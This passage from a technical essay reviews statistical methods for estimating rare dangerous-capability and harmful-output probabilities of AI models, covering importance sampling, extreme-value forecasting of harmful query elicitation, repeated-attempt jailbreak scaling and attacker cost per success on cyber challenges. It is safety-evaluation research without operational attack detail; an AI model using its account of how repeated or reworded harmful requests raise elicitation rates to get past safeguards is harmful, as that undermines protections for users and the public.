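| Puzzle hunt through folders (5) | 46% | 39% (48%) | 79% | 0.4% |
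| Calculate quantities of a gas (2) | 58% | 56% (65%) | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly (8) | 96% | 95% (97%) | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, only one of the ten true rates fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval, on the script-editing task, where the estimate was ten times too low. This was also the only task with a true rate below 10%, and so the only test in the range the method is meant for. The estimate may have been too low because few attempts passed the first step. All attempts at the second step start from those few successes, which may be unusually poor starting points, and the interval doesn't account for this.

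Under outcome grading, seven of the ten true rates fell outside the interval, and the estimate was too low each time. Two of the seven missed by so little that noise in the 100 full attempts could explain the gap. The other five estimates were too low because the method counts only one route to success. An agent that skips a step, does the steps in another order or finds an unplanned shortcut still succeeds, but the product omits that success. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks become more complex, since a large codebase, for example, offers many valid places to start debugging.

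How bad these results look depends on the scale. An estimate of 39% for a true rate of 79% is off by 40 percentage points, but only by 0.3 orders of magnitude. Apart from the script-editing task, every estimate was within a factor of about two, which would be accurate enough to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. But most of the errors were underestimates, which is the unsafe direction, so the product is better read as the probability of succeeding by one route than as an upper limit on p. The product can also be too high if the evaluator starts the later steps from a human-written solution, as Phuong and colleagues did, and that solution is a better starting point than the model's own work.

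### Converting expert help into bits

The second proposal, for steps that the model never passes alone, is the method from the first section that converts an expert's picks into bits. Picking the i-th suggestion counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits. This formula comes from information theory, in which naming an item that had probability w in advance takes −log2(w) bits. Phuong and colleagues gave the i-th suggestion an advance probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to 1.

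On a task with ten trivial steps, where any move would work, the model succeeds practically every time and the expert always picks the first suggestion. Each pick still counts as one bit, so the total is ten bits and the estimate is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. No ten-step task can get a higher estimate, and for a 100-step task the maximum is about 10⁻³⁰.

The table shows this. GPT-3.5 doubled a number repeatedly with 96% success, but the estimate from expert help was 0.4%, which is what eight steps at one bit each would give. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates correlated little with the true rates across the ten tasks. They made only three expert-guided runs per task. They also left out the runs that failed, since a probability of zero would need infinitely many bits. Including those runs as zeros would have lowered the averages further.

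No conversion from bits to probabilities can fix this. An evaluator could take an easy task and add trivial steps to the end, such as printing a greeting, until it takes as many bits as a hard task. The two tasks would then have the same bit count but very different success probabilities.

A sound estimate would use the share of useful suggestions at each step instead of the rank of the first useful one. If 12 of 16 suggestions would help, the factor for that step should be near 3/4, whatever their order. Expert guidance can still show what a model can do with a little help and where it needs the most help. Those observations are useful in a report, but the bit total shouldn't appear there as a probability.

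### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study queries that ask for harmful information in different words. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. From a small set of queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. This differs from the success probability p for task A, which describes repeated attempts at one fixed task.

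The forecast uses the score −log(−log p), which is the negative of the complementary log-log of the failure probability, 1 − p. Squaring p lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69. The probabilities 10%, 1%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million are equally spaced on this scale because each is the square of the one before.

Let S(s) be the share of queries whose score exceeds s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape known as the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S(s) is close to a straight line at high scores:

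log S(s) = a·s + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. Let s_n be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(s_n) = 1/n, so −log n = a·s_n + b, and therefore

s_n = −(log n + b) / a

The score of the riskiest query in n thus rises in a straight line with log n. (The paper prints log n − b in this formula, which is a slip in the sign.)

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The score rises by 0.69 when n increases tenfold. If this linear trend continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries once each would very probably have seen no harmful answer.

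To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. Across four Claude models, the average error in log10 p was 1.7 for the line and 2.4 for the normal distribution, which correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the normal distribution did so in 72%.

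The forecasts were off by an average factor of 50, but the errors were uneven. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method gives no uncertainty estimate to help a user tell which kind of forecast they have.

The elicitation probabilities in this test were also stand-ins, because Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which needs only a single pass through the model. The same information can be phrased in many ways, so this understates the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, they sampled up to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The highest probabilities often followed the expected line there too, with some noise.

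The method needs test queries drawn from the same population as the later queries. Attackers break this condition by changing their queries in response to what works. An evaluator with a dozen hand-built cyber tasks doesn't have a random sample from any population of attacks, so a line fitted to the scores on those tasks would mean little. The method works better when the evaluator can generate thousands of variations of one short request.

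### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an altered version that gives them more often, then correcting for the difference. Each harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 times and the altered model gives it once in 10, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. Measuring expert help in bits amounts to a form of importance sampling that uses incorrect weights.

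Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models with safety training. They first showed that ordinary testing misses many harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer.

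With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their importance-sampling estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples. The method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate weakens as p falls, because the direct samples used to check them become unreliable too. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains no harmful answers 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. Some of their published estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

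If the original model has ways of producing harmful answers that the altered model rarely uses, most importance sampling estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. For example, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a harmful output after sampling with a method designed for the narrower definition. The reused estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low.

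The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and relies on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer exchanges but did not test it. An agent's attempt at a cyber task can involve millions of tokens, and each attempt's weight is a product over all of its tokens. Small differences between the two models could therefore give a few attempts nearly all of the total weight.

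A precise estimate for one request can also be misleading. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. An estimate accurate to within 20% for one wording may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for another.

### Redirecting effort partway through

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues suggested drawing on the wider field of rare-event simulation and named weighted ensemble sampling as one candidate. Liu and colleagues adapted this method to language models in October 2026. It uses only the original model, so the evaluator doesn't have to build an altered one.

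The evaluator starts many answers at once and pauses them at set points. At each pause, the evaluator groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare outcome, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. The evaluator then adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 1%, and only two look promising. The evaluator might continue with 50 copies of the promising ones, each with a weight of 0.04%, and 50 ordinary ones, each with a weight of 1.96%. If five of the promising copies end in the rare outcome and no ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

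The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, so a bad grouping only wastes samples. This is an important advantage over splitting a task into fixed steps, where a badly chosen step excludes real successes.

The method can waste many samples, though. Liu and colleagues tested it on a small story-writing model that had about a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story from one opening. With random groups, the method needed more than five times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. With groups based on the model's internal activity early in the story and on a toxicity score later, three versions were 1 to 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. These versions estimated the probability as zero in only 3% to 9% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling with the same budget.

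Liu and colleagues report that the averages of these three versions were within 5% of the reference value, while the method of Angell and colleagues was 35% off. This comparison is too noisy to rank the methods. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives it a standard error of 28%. Each method's average over 40 runs has a standard error of at least 25% of the true value.

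They also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In the category with the lowest success rate, 0.25%, the estimates varied between runs by about 0.07 percentage points, less than half of what the binomial formula predicts for direct sampling. In the two categories where success was more common, at 2.6% and 3.8%, the estimates varied at least as much as they would with direct sampling. Direct sampling is simpler and seems to be as good until successes become quite rare.

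Weighted ensemble sampling seems the most natural of these methods for long agentic tasks, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on text generation. For a cyber task, an evaluator would have to copy the whole simulated network at each pause and find a measure of progress that doesn't favour one expected route too heavily.

### How the error measure picks the winner

Which of these methods looks best can depend on the scale used to measure error. In the main test by Jones and colleagues, the average absolute errors were all below 2 percentage points, while the average log error was 1.7. In their smaller test with repeated sampling, the average absolute error was 17 points, while the average log error was only 0.17. They report both measures because the forecasts in the main test look about ten times better on the absolute scale and ten times worse on the log scale.

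Squared error on the probability scale gives almost no weight to rare events. If the true probability is 1 in a million and the estimate is 1 in a billion, the estimate is a thousand times too low, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹². Estimating 41% when the truth is 40% gives a squared error of 10⁻⁴, which is 100 million times larger. In an average over many tasks, the tasks where success is common would determine how the methods rank. Squared error on the log scale is the same for every thousandfold error, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of these methods often return.

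Log error is also not proper, meaning that reporting the true probability does not minimise the expected loss. Suppose an evaluator thinks that p is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is about 1 in 2,000, and reporting that number would minimise the expected value of a proper loss. Expected squared log error is instead lowest at the midpoint on the log scale, 1 in 10,000, which is about five times too low.

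Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/e − log(p/e) − 1, where p is the true probability and e the estimate. It is proper and scale-invariant, meaning it depends only on the ratio of p to e. But it too is infinite when e is zero, so they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, which can't be zero if b is positive. They fitted a, b and c to minimise the loss, which is possible on a benchmark but not in a real evaluation, because it requires knowing the true probabilities.

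*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of losses that avoids the problem. The loss is the integral of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) as t runs from the true probability p to the estimate e. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an overestimate by the same factor. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and above that the penalty for underestimates is larger. With ε = 0, the family includes squared error (α = 0, apart from a factor of a half) and the Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2). When averaging over tasks, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that a tenfold miss counts about the same at every p.

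| Loss | Proper | Scale-invariant | Finite for an estimate of zero | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, at p = 1 in a million | yes | no | yes | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Squared log10 error | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | yes | yes | no | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | yes | nearly | yes | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The new loss gives an estimate of zero a finite penalty, but the size of the penalty depends on ε, which the evaluator chooses. At α = 1.5 and the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. The rankings of methods in their experiments stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

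Those experiments use a benchmark that Wu and Hilton built. In it, a small language model is given random text of a certain kind, and the event occurs when the model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion direct samples to establish the true probabilities, which lie between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each of their estimation methods was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. Two methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the event. A third splits each of the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

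In 2024, both importance-sampling methods beat the recombination method, but they did worse than it when Parulekar and Liu left estimates of zero unchanged and scored all the methods with the new loss. This was because the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest events and returned zero. For the smallest model on one type of text, at α = 1.5, their losses were 118 and 539, compared with 53 for recombination. The reversal was also partly due to Parulekar and Liu fixing an error in the public code for recombination, which improved that method's results.

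They also added their own method, which splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones, much like the steps of a task, but defines them automatically from the model's activations. At α = 1.5, this method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. Recombination did better at α = 2 and on the Itakura–Saito loss. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, so only the choice of loss changed the ranking. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and a loss with a high α penalizes overestimates only lightly. On the Itakura–Saito loss, an estimate that is a thousand times too high has a loss of 5.9, which is less than the loss for an estimate ten times too low.

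Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. An evaluator who follows this advice may select the method that overestimates risk the most. It seems better to choose the estimator with a roughly symmetric loss and account for the harm of a missed danger when deciding how to act on the estimate, because readers can then see how much caution was added.

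The benchmark's smallest probabilities are uncertain. A probability of 1 in a billion corresponds to about four hits in 4.3 billion samples, so the value treated as true has a standard error of nearly 50% of its size. The models have one to four layers, and the event is a single token. Parulekar and Liu did not test whether the same ranking holds for modern models or for outcomes that take many steps.

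## Using the estimate in a decision

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model whose success probability on task B is 10% or more. The invented model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts (4%). Whether that is clearly below the threshold depends on how the evaluator measures the gap.

| Method | Distance below 10% | Chance of a result this low if p were 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald, on probability | 2.2 standard errors | 1.5% |
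| Wald, on log-odds | 1.4 standard errors | 8.7% |
| Exact binomial test | – | 11% |

At the conventional 5% significance level, only the first method puts the model safely below the threshold. The exact test is the most trustworthy because it needs no approximation. The first method calculates its standard error from the observed rate of 4%. If the true rate were at the 10% threshold, the standard error would be larger, and the observed rate would be only 1.4 standard errors below the threshold.

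To find the probability that p is above 10%, the evaluator needs a posterior distribution, which the exact test doesn't provide. That probability is about 10% with a flat prior on p, 6.5% with the Jeffreys prior, and 3.7% with a flat prior on log-odds. If the evaluator accepts a risk of at most 5%, the choice of prior can also change the decision, so the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

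The advantage of the posterior probability is that a developer can weigh it against the consequences of a wrong decision. If wrongly leaving out the safeguards would be 19 times as bad as wrongly adding them, the developer should add them whenever the probability that p exceeds the threshold is above 1 in 20. A different ratio would give a different cut-off, so 5% has no special status.

The burden of proof matters at least as much as the scale. Two successes in 50 don't show that p is below 10%, and they certainly don't show that it is above 10%. A policy that requires safeguards until the developer has shown that p is below the threshold would require them here, while a policy that waits for proof of danger would not. More attempts could settle the question. With 4 successes in 100, which is the same rate, the exact test gives 2.4%. (If the evaluator adds attempts only because the first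 result was inconclusive, the exact test needs a correction for the second look. The posterior doesn't.)

### Intervals and margins around a threshold

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues suggest checking whether a credible interval or a highest-density interval overlaps the threshold, which is 25% correct answers in their example. With a highest-density interval, the result can depend on the scale. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts and the evaluator uses a flat prior on p. The 95% highest-density interval runs from 2.6% to 23.8% if the evaluator computes it on the probability scale, and from 3.9% to 27.0% if they compute it on the log-odds scale and convert the endpoints back. Only the second interval includes 25%, although both describe the same posterior.

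The posterior probability that p exceeds 25% is a better criterion because it is 3.1% on either scale. The interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, 3.6% to 25.8%, includes the 25% threshold because 3.1% is more than the 2.5% left above the interval's upper end. An evaluator who meant to tolerate a 5% risk, but required the whole interval to lie below the threshold, would have applied a 2.5% limit without noticing.

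Developers often want a safety margin, so that they act before a model reaches the threshold. "Half the threshold" has a different meaning on each scale. For a threshold of 10%, half the probability is 5%, but half the log-odds is −1.10, which converts back to 25%, above the threshold. The table compares three margins that set the action point below the threshold.

| Threshold | Half the probability | Half the odds | One unit lower in log-odds |
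| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% | 77% |

Task B's success rate of 4% meets the first two margins for a 10% threshold and narrowly misses the third. The right scale for a margin depends on what it guards against. A fixed step in log-odds is a reasonable choice if better prompts or tools might make the model more capable, because regressions usually represent gains in ability that way. Halving the probability keeps the expected number of successes the same if there are twice as many attackers as expected.

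### Expected harm

A threshold test doesn't account for how far p might be above the threshold, but an expected-harm calculation does. If attackers make N attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected annual damage is N × D × p. When p is uncertain, the evaluator has to multiply N × D by the mean of p on the probability scale, not the median.

For rare events, the mean of p can be much larger than the median. Suppose indirect methods give a median of 0.1% for p and a 95% interval from 0.001% to 10%. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, the mean is about 1.1%, or 11 times the median. About half of that mean comes from values above 10%, even though there is only a 1 in 40 chance that p is that high. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the expected annual damage is $11 million, but using the median would give $1 million.

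The mean also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which the interval doesn't determine. If the uncertainty instead follows a normal distribution on log p, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here about 2.35. The mean is then 1.6%. But this distribution gives a 0.2% chance that p is above 100%, and those impossible values contribute more than a quarter of the mean. If we know only the median and the two ends of the interval, the mean could be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.3%.

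Using the mean makes badly measured tasks look dangerous simply because they are badly measured. This is correct when estimating expected harm, because a wide interval includes some very bad possibilities. More testing would usually lower the mean, but occasionally it would raise it a lot.

### Models that multiply the steps to harm

The success probability on a task is only one factor in real-world harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the risk-management group SaferAI, multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They calculate the probability that an attempt succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, the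 step's probability is the probability that at least one works.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It measures risk as expected annual economic damage and takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Because little data links AI systems to real damage, the inputs are mostly judgements. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, nine security experts estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

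Multiplying the best guesses would be a mistake. Murray and colleagues explain that experts tend to report the most likely value (the mode), and that combining modes doesn't give a useful statistic for the total risk. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the expert's uncertainty about each step's probability follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which has a mode of 12.5% and a mean of 20%. The product of the modes is 0.024%. If the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is 0.16%, nearly seven times higher. If the expert's errors are shared, so that all four steps have the same unknown probability, the mean is 0.70%, or 29 times the product of the modes.

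The damage estimates can be even more skewed. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a mode m, a highest value b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If the distribution fitted to an expert's answers has a = $10,000, m = $100,000 and b = $10 million, its mean is $1.7 million, about 17 times the most likely value.

Uncertainty in the estimates can be carried through to the final result by fitting a distribution to each estimate, drawing a value for every factor, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. Taking all the values in a draw from a single expert keeps an optimistic expert's estimates together, but it doesn't allow for one expert being wrong about several steps in the same direction.

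In the models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, so measuring p more precisely might do little to narrow the uncertainty in the total. To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

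The methodology paper warns that the method probably underestimates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling those attacks separately. The method also leaves out the effect of p on the number of attackers, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more of them. If the number of attempts rises in proportion to p, the expected number of successes rises with p², so an increase from 1% to 2% quadruples the expected harm. Defenders would respond too, which would lower the harm. Expected harm is therefore proportional to p only if attackers and defenders don't change their behaviour.

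### Attackers who try again

If an attacker needs only one success against a particular target, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one success, not the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts, as calculated so far. For k independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so at p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. On the complementary log-log scale, making 100 attempts adds log 100, or 4.61, to the value for a single attempt.

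A threshold is much harder to test when the attacker can retry. After 50 failures at task A, the upper 95% bound on p is 5.8%. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, the corresponding bound on the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(100/50), or 99.75%, so the 50 failures rule out almost nothing. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 2,840 failures in a row.

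A posterior mean doesn't remove the problem. The 50 failures imply a 66% chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts under a flat prior on p, and a 42% chance under the Jeffreys prior. Neither number is very informative about the model, since the failures are compatible with almost any value for that chance.

The formula also assumes every attempt has the same p. As with the average of tasks A, B and C, it can be badly wrong when p varies between targets, even if attempts at each target are independent. Researchers had found that when language models attempt a set of problems many times, the share left unsolved tends to fall as a power law, roughly a × k^(−b) after k attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because (1 − p)^k falls exponentially, which is much faster. They studied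 small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to get frontier models to answer 159 harmful prompts. The failure probability on each individual problem or prompt did fall exponentially.

The power law comes from averaging across problems. Models solve the easy problems in a few attempts, so the ones left are increasingly those with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p across problems is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception, with failures that fell faster than a power law. It complied with every harmful prompt within the budget, so it had no prompts with a tiny p to slow the average's decline.

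The table compares two sets of targets, each with an average success probability (p) of 1% per attempt. In the first set, every target has p = 1%. In the second, p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so most targets are very hard and a few are easy.

| Attempts per target | Share breached, same p | Share breached, varying p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
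| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

For the varying targets, 100 attempts shift the average by only 3.2 on the complementary log-log scale, instead of 4.6.

The slower growth is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who doesn't care which targets they breach can spread their attempts across many. With the varying targets, 10,000 attempts at 10,000 different targets breach 100 of them on average, while 100 attempts at each of 100 targets breach 22. Persistence matters most to an attacker who wants a particular target, and for that attacker the average over targets is the wrong number to use.

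Predicting success over many attempts therefore requires an estimate of how p is distributed, especially near zero. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared ways of doing this from small samples. They used mathematics, coding and harmful-request data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, which let them check the predictions. The most common method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The estimator from Schaeffer and colleagues did better but consistently predicted too little success at large k. (Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers.)

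Their own method fits a beta-binomial model to the counts of successes and then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution. It also assigns each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, since the hard problems determine the average at large k. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods across the models and datasets tested.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should be careful with this method. The data couldn't test probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. A beta distribution also gives every problem some chance of success, so the fitted curve approaches 100% as attempts increase. If there are tasks the model can't do at all, the real curve would level off below 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also assume fresh, independent attempts, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures.

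### What a success costs

Attackers pay for each attempt, so Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. Two of its own cyber challenges show why this can change the assessment.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per successful run | Expected cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
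| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often at the second challenge, but a success there cost more than four times as much. Irregular argues that challenges with costs this manageable should count as practically solved, despite the low success rates. This argument is persuasive when the attackers are criminals who target many systems and lose little when they fail. Cost per success also reflects drops in a model's price, which success rates do not. If a new model is no more capable but 100 times cheaper, an attack that used to cost $100,000 costs $1,000.

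The expected cost is an average, and a particular attacker may pay much more. At 1.7% per attempt, someone who has spent $224 on the first challenge has about a 36% chance of not having succeeded. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 175 attempts, or $670. For a decision about attackers with a limited budget, the probability of success within that budget is more informative than the expected cost.

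The measure also depends on when the evaluator stops each run. Successful runs at the second challenge cost $7.15 on average, while failed ones cost about $42 because they continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run finished before it had cost $10, an attacker who gave up on each run at that point would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. The averages don't show whether this is possible, but an evaluator who has the cost of each run could check. Reporting the lowest expected cost over different stopping points would be useful, since a sensible attacker would look for it.

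Irregular lists other limits. Prices fall over time, so a report should include token counts, and skilled attackers may have cheaper set-ups than the evaluator's. More fundamentally, cost is the wrong measure when failure has serious consequences, as it does for a state-backed group attacking one well-guarded system. Suppose each failed attempt adds a loss F. The expected number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p, so the expected cost rises by F(1 − p)/p. At p = 1.7% and F = $100,000, this adds about $5.8 million to the $224. For such an attacker, the relevant quantity is the odds of failure, or p itself if the first failure prevents further attempts.

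Uncertainty about p also affects the expected cost of a success, which is the cost per attempt times the mean of 1/p and is therefore very sensitive to small values of p. Suppose each attempt at task B costs $20. Dividing the total of $1,000 by the two successes gives $500 per success. The posterior mean is $510 with a flat prior on p, $667 with the Jeffreys prior and $980 with a flat prior on log-odds.

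For task A, which had no successes, the posterior mean of 1/p, the expected number of attempts needed for a success, is infinite under both the flat prior on p and the Jeffreys prior. With the flat prior, the posterior density is nearly constant close to zero, so p is about a tenth as likely to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The lower range requires about ten times as many attempts, so it adds almost the same amount to the mean. Every tenfold range below it does too, so the total has no limit. In general, a beta posterior with parameters a and b gives a mean of (a + b − 1)/(a − 1) for 1/p if a is above 1, and an infinite mean otherwise.

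When the expected cost comes out infinite, the evaluator can report a lower bound instead, because an infinite estimate doesn't mean that the task is impossible or that attackers can't afford it. The 95% upper bound on p after n failures is about 3/n, so the 95% lower bound on the expected cost is about a third of what the evaluator has spent. For task A, this is roughly $340. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent on an unsolved task, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The lower bounds for these are about $3,300 and 67 cents.

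Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely capability boundary. That inference is too strong for small samples, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

### How the frameworks word their thresholds

The policies these estimates are supposed to inform mostly don't specify a scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, describes capability thresholds as points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework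 remains the foundation of its approach.

This wording implies a few ordered levels with no particular distance between them, so it is compatible with any scale that preserves order. Problems begin when an evaluator turns "reaches High" into a number, such as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, because someone then has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the standard of proof and the margin. The word "minimized" raises a different problem because it refers to risk, which a capability test doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can therefore tell from the test how far the safeguards have reduced the risk or whether that is enough.

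The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, commits developers to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies had typically only compared evaluation results with capability thresholds.

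The code accepts several formats for the estimate, including a probability distribution, a purely qualitative score such as "moderate", and a matrix that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The matrix implies the ordinary probability scale, since expected harm is probability multiplied by damage. But this is the probability of harm in the world, and p is only one input to it. A matrix can also be very coarse. For example, a cell for a probability of 0.1% to 1% and damage of €10 million to €100 million covers expected harms from €10,000 to €1 million.

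The code requires developers to judge whether a risk is acceptable using measurable tiers of model capability, which they may supplement with estimates of risk. They also have to apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The margin must be "appropriate", but the code doesn't specify a scale or a level of confidence. The first two reasons for the margin concern ability, which suggests setting it in log-odds. A failing safeguard would let more dangerous attempts reach the model, which suggests a margin on the probability scale. Developers have to report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, so a reviewer could at least ask which scale they used.

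AIGI, a research group at Oxford, describes an alternative in which the tiers depend on expected harm (AIGI, 2025). Aviation has a similar limit, which Murray and colleagues give as an example. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Flight tests alone could never establish this, since by the rule of three they would have to run for three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers have to rely on models of how the parts fail.

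An evaluator can convert a limit on harm into a limit on p, but that limit may be too small to test. Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 million of expected damage a year from one kind of attack, and analysts expect 1,000 attempts a year at $2 million per success. The mean of p must then stay below 0.05%. With a flat prior on p, an evaluator would need about 2,000 consecutive failures to bring the posterior mean down to 0.05%, and about 6,000 to do the same for the upper 95% bound.

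## Writing the result so that readers draw the right conclusion

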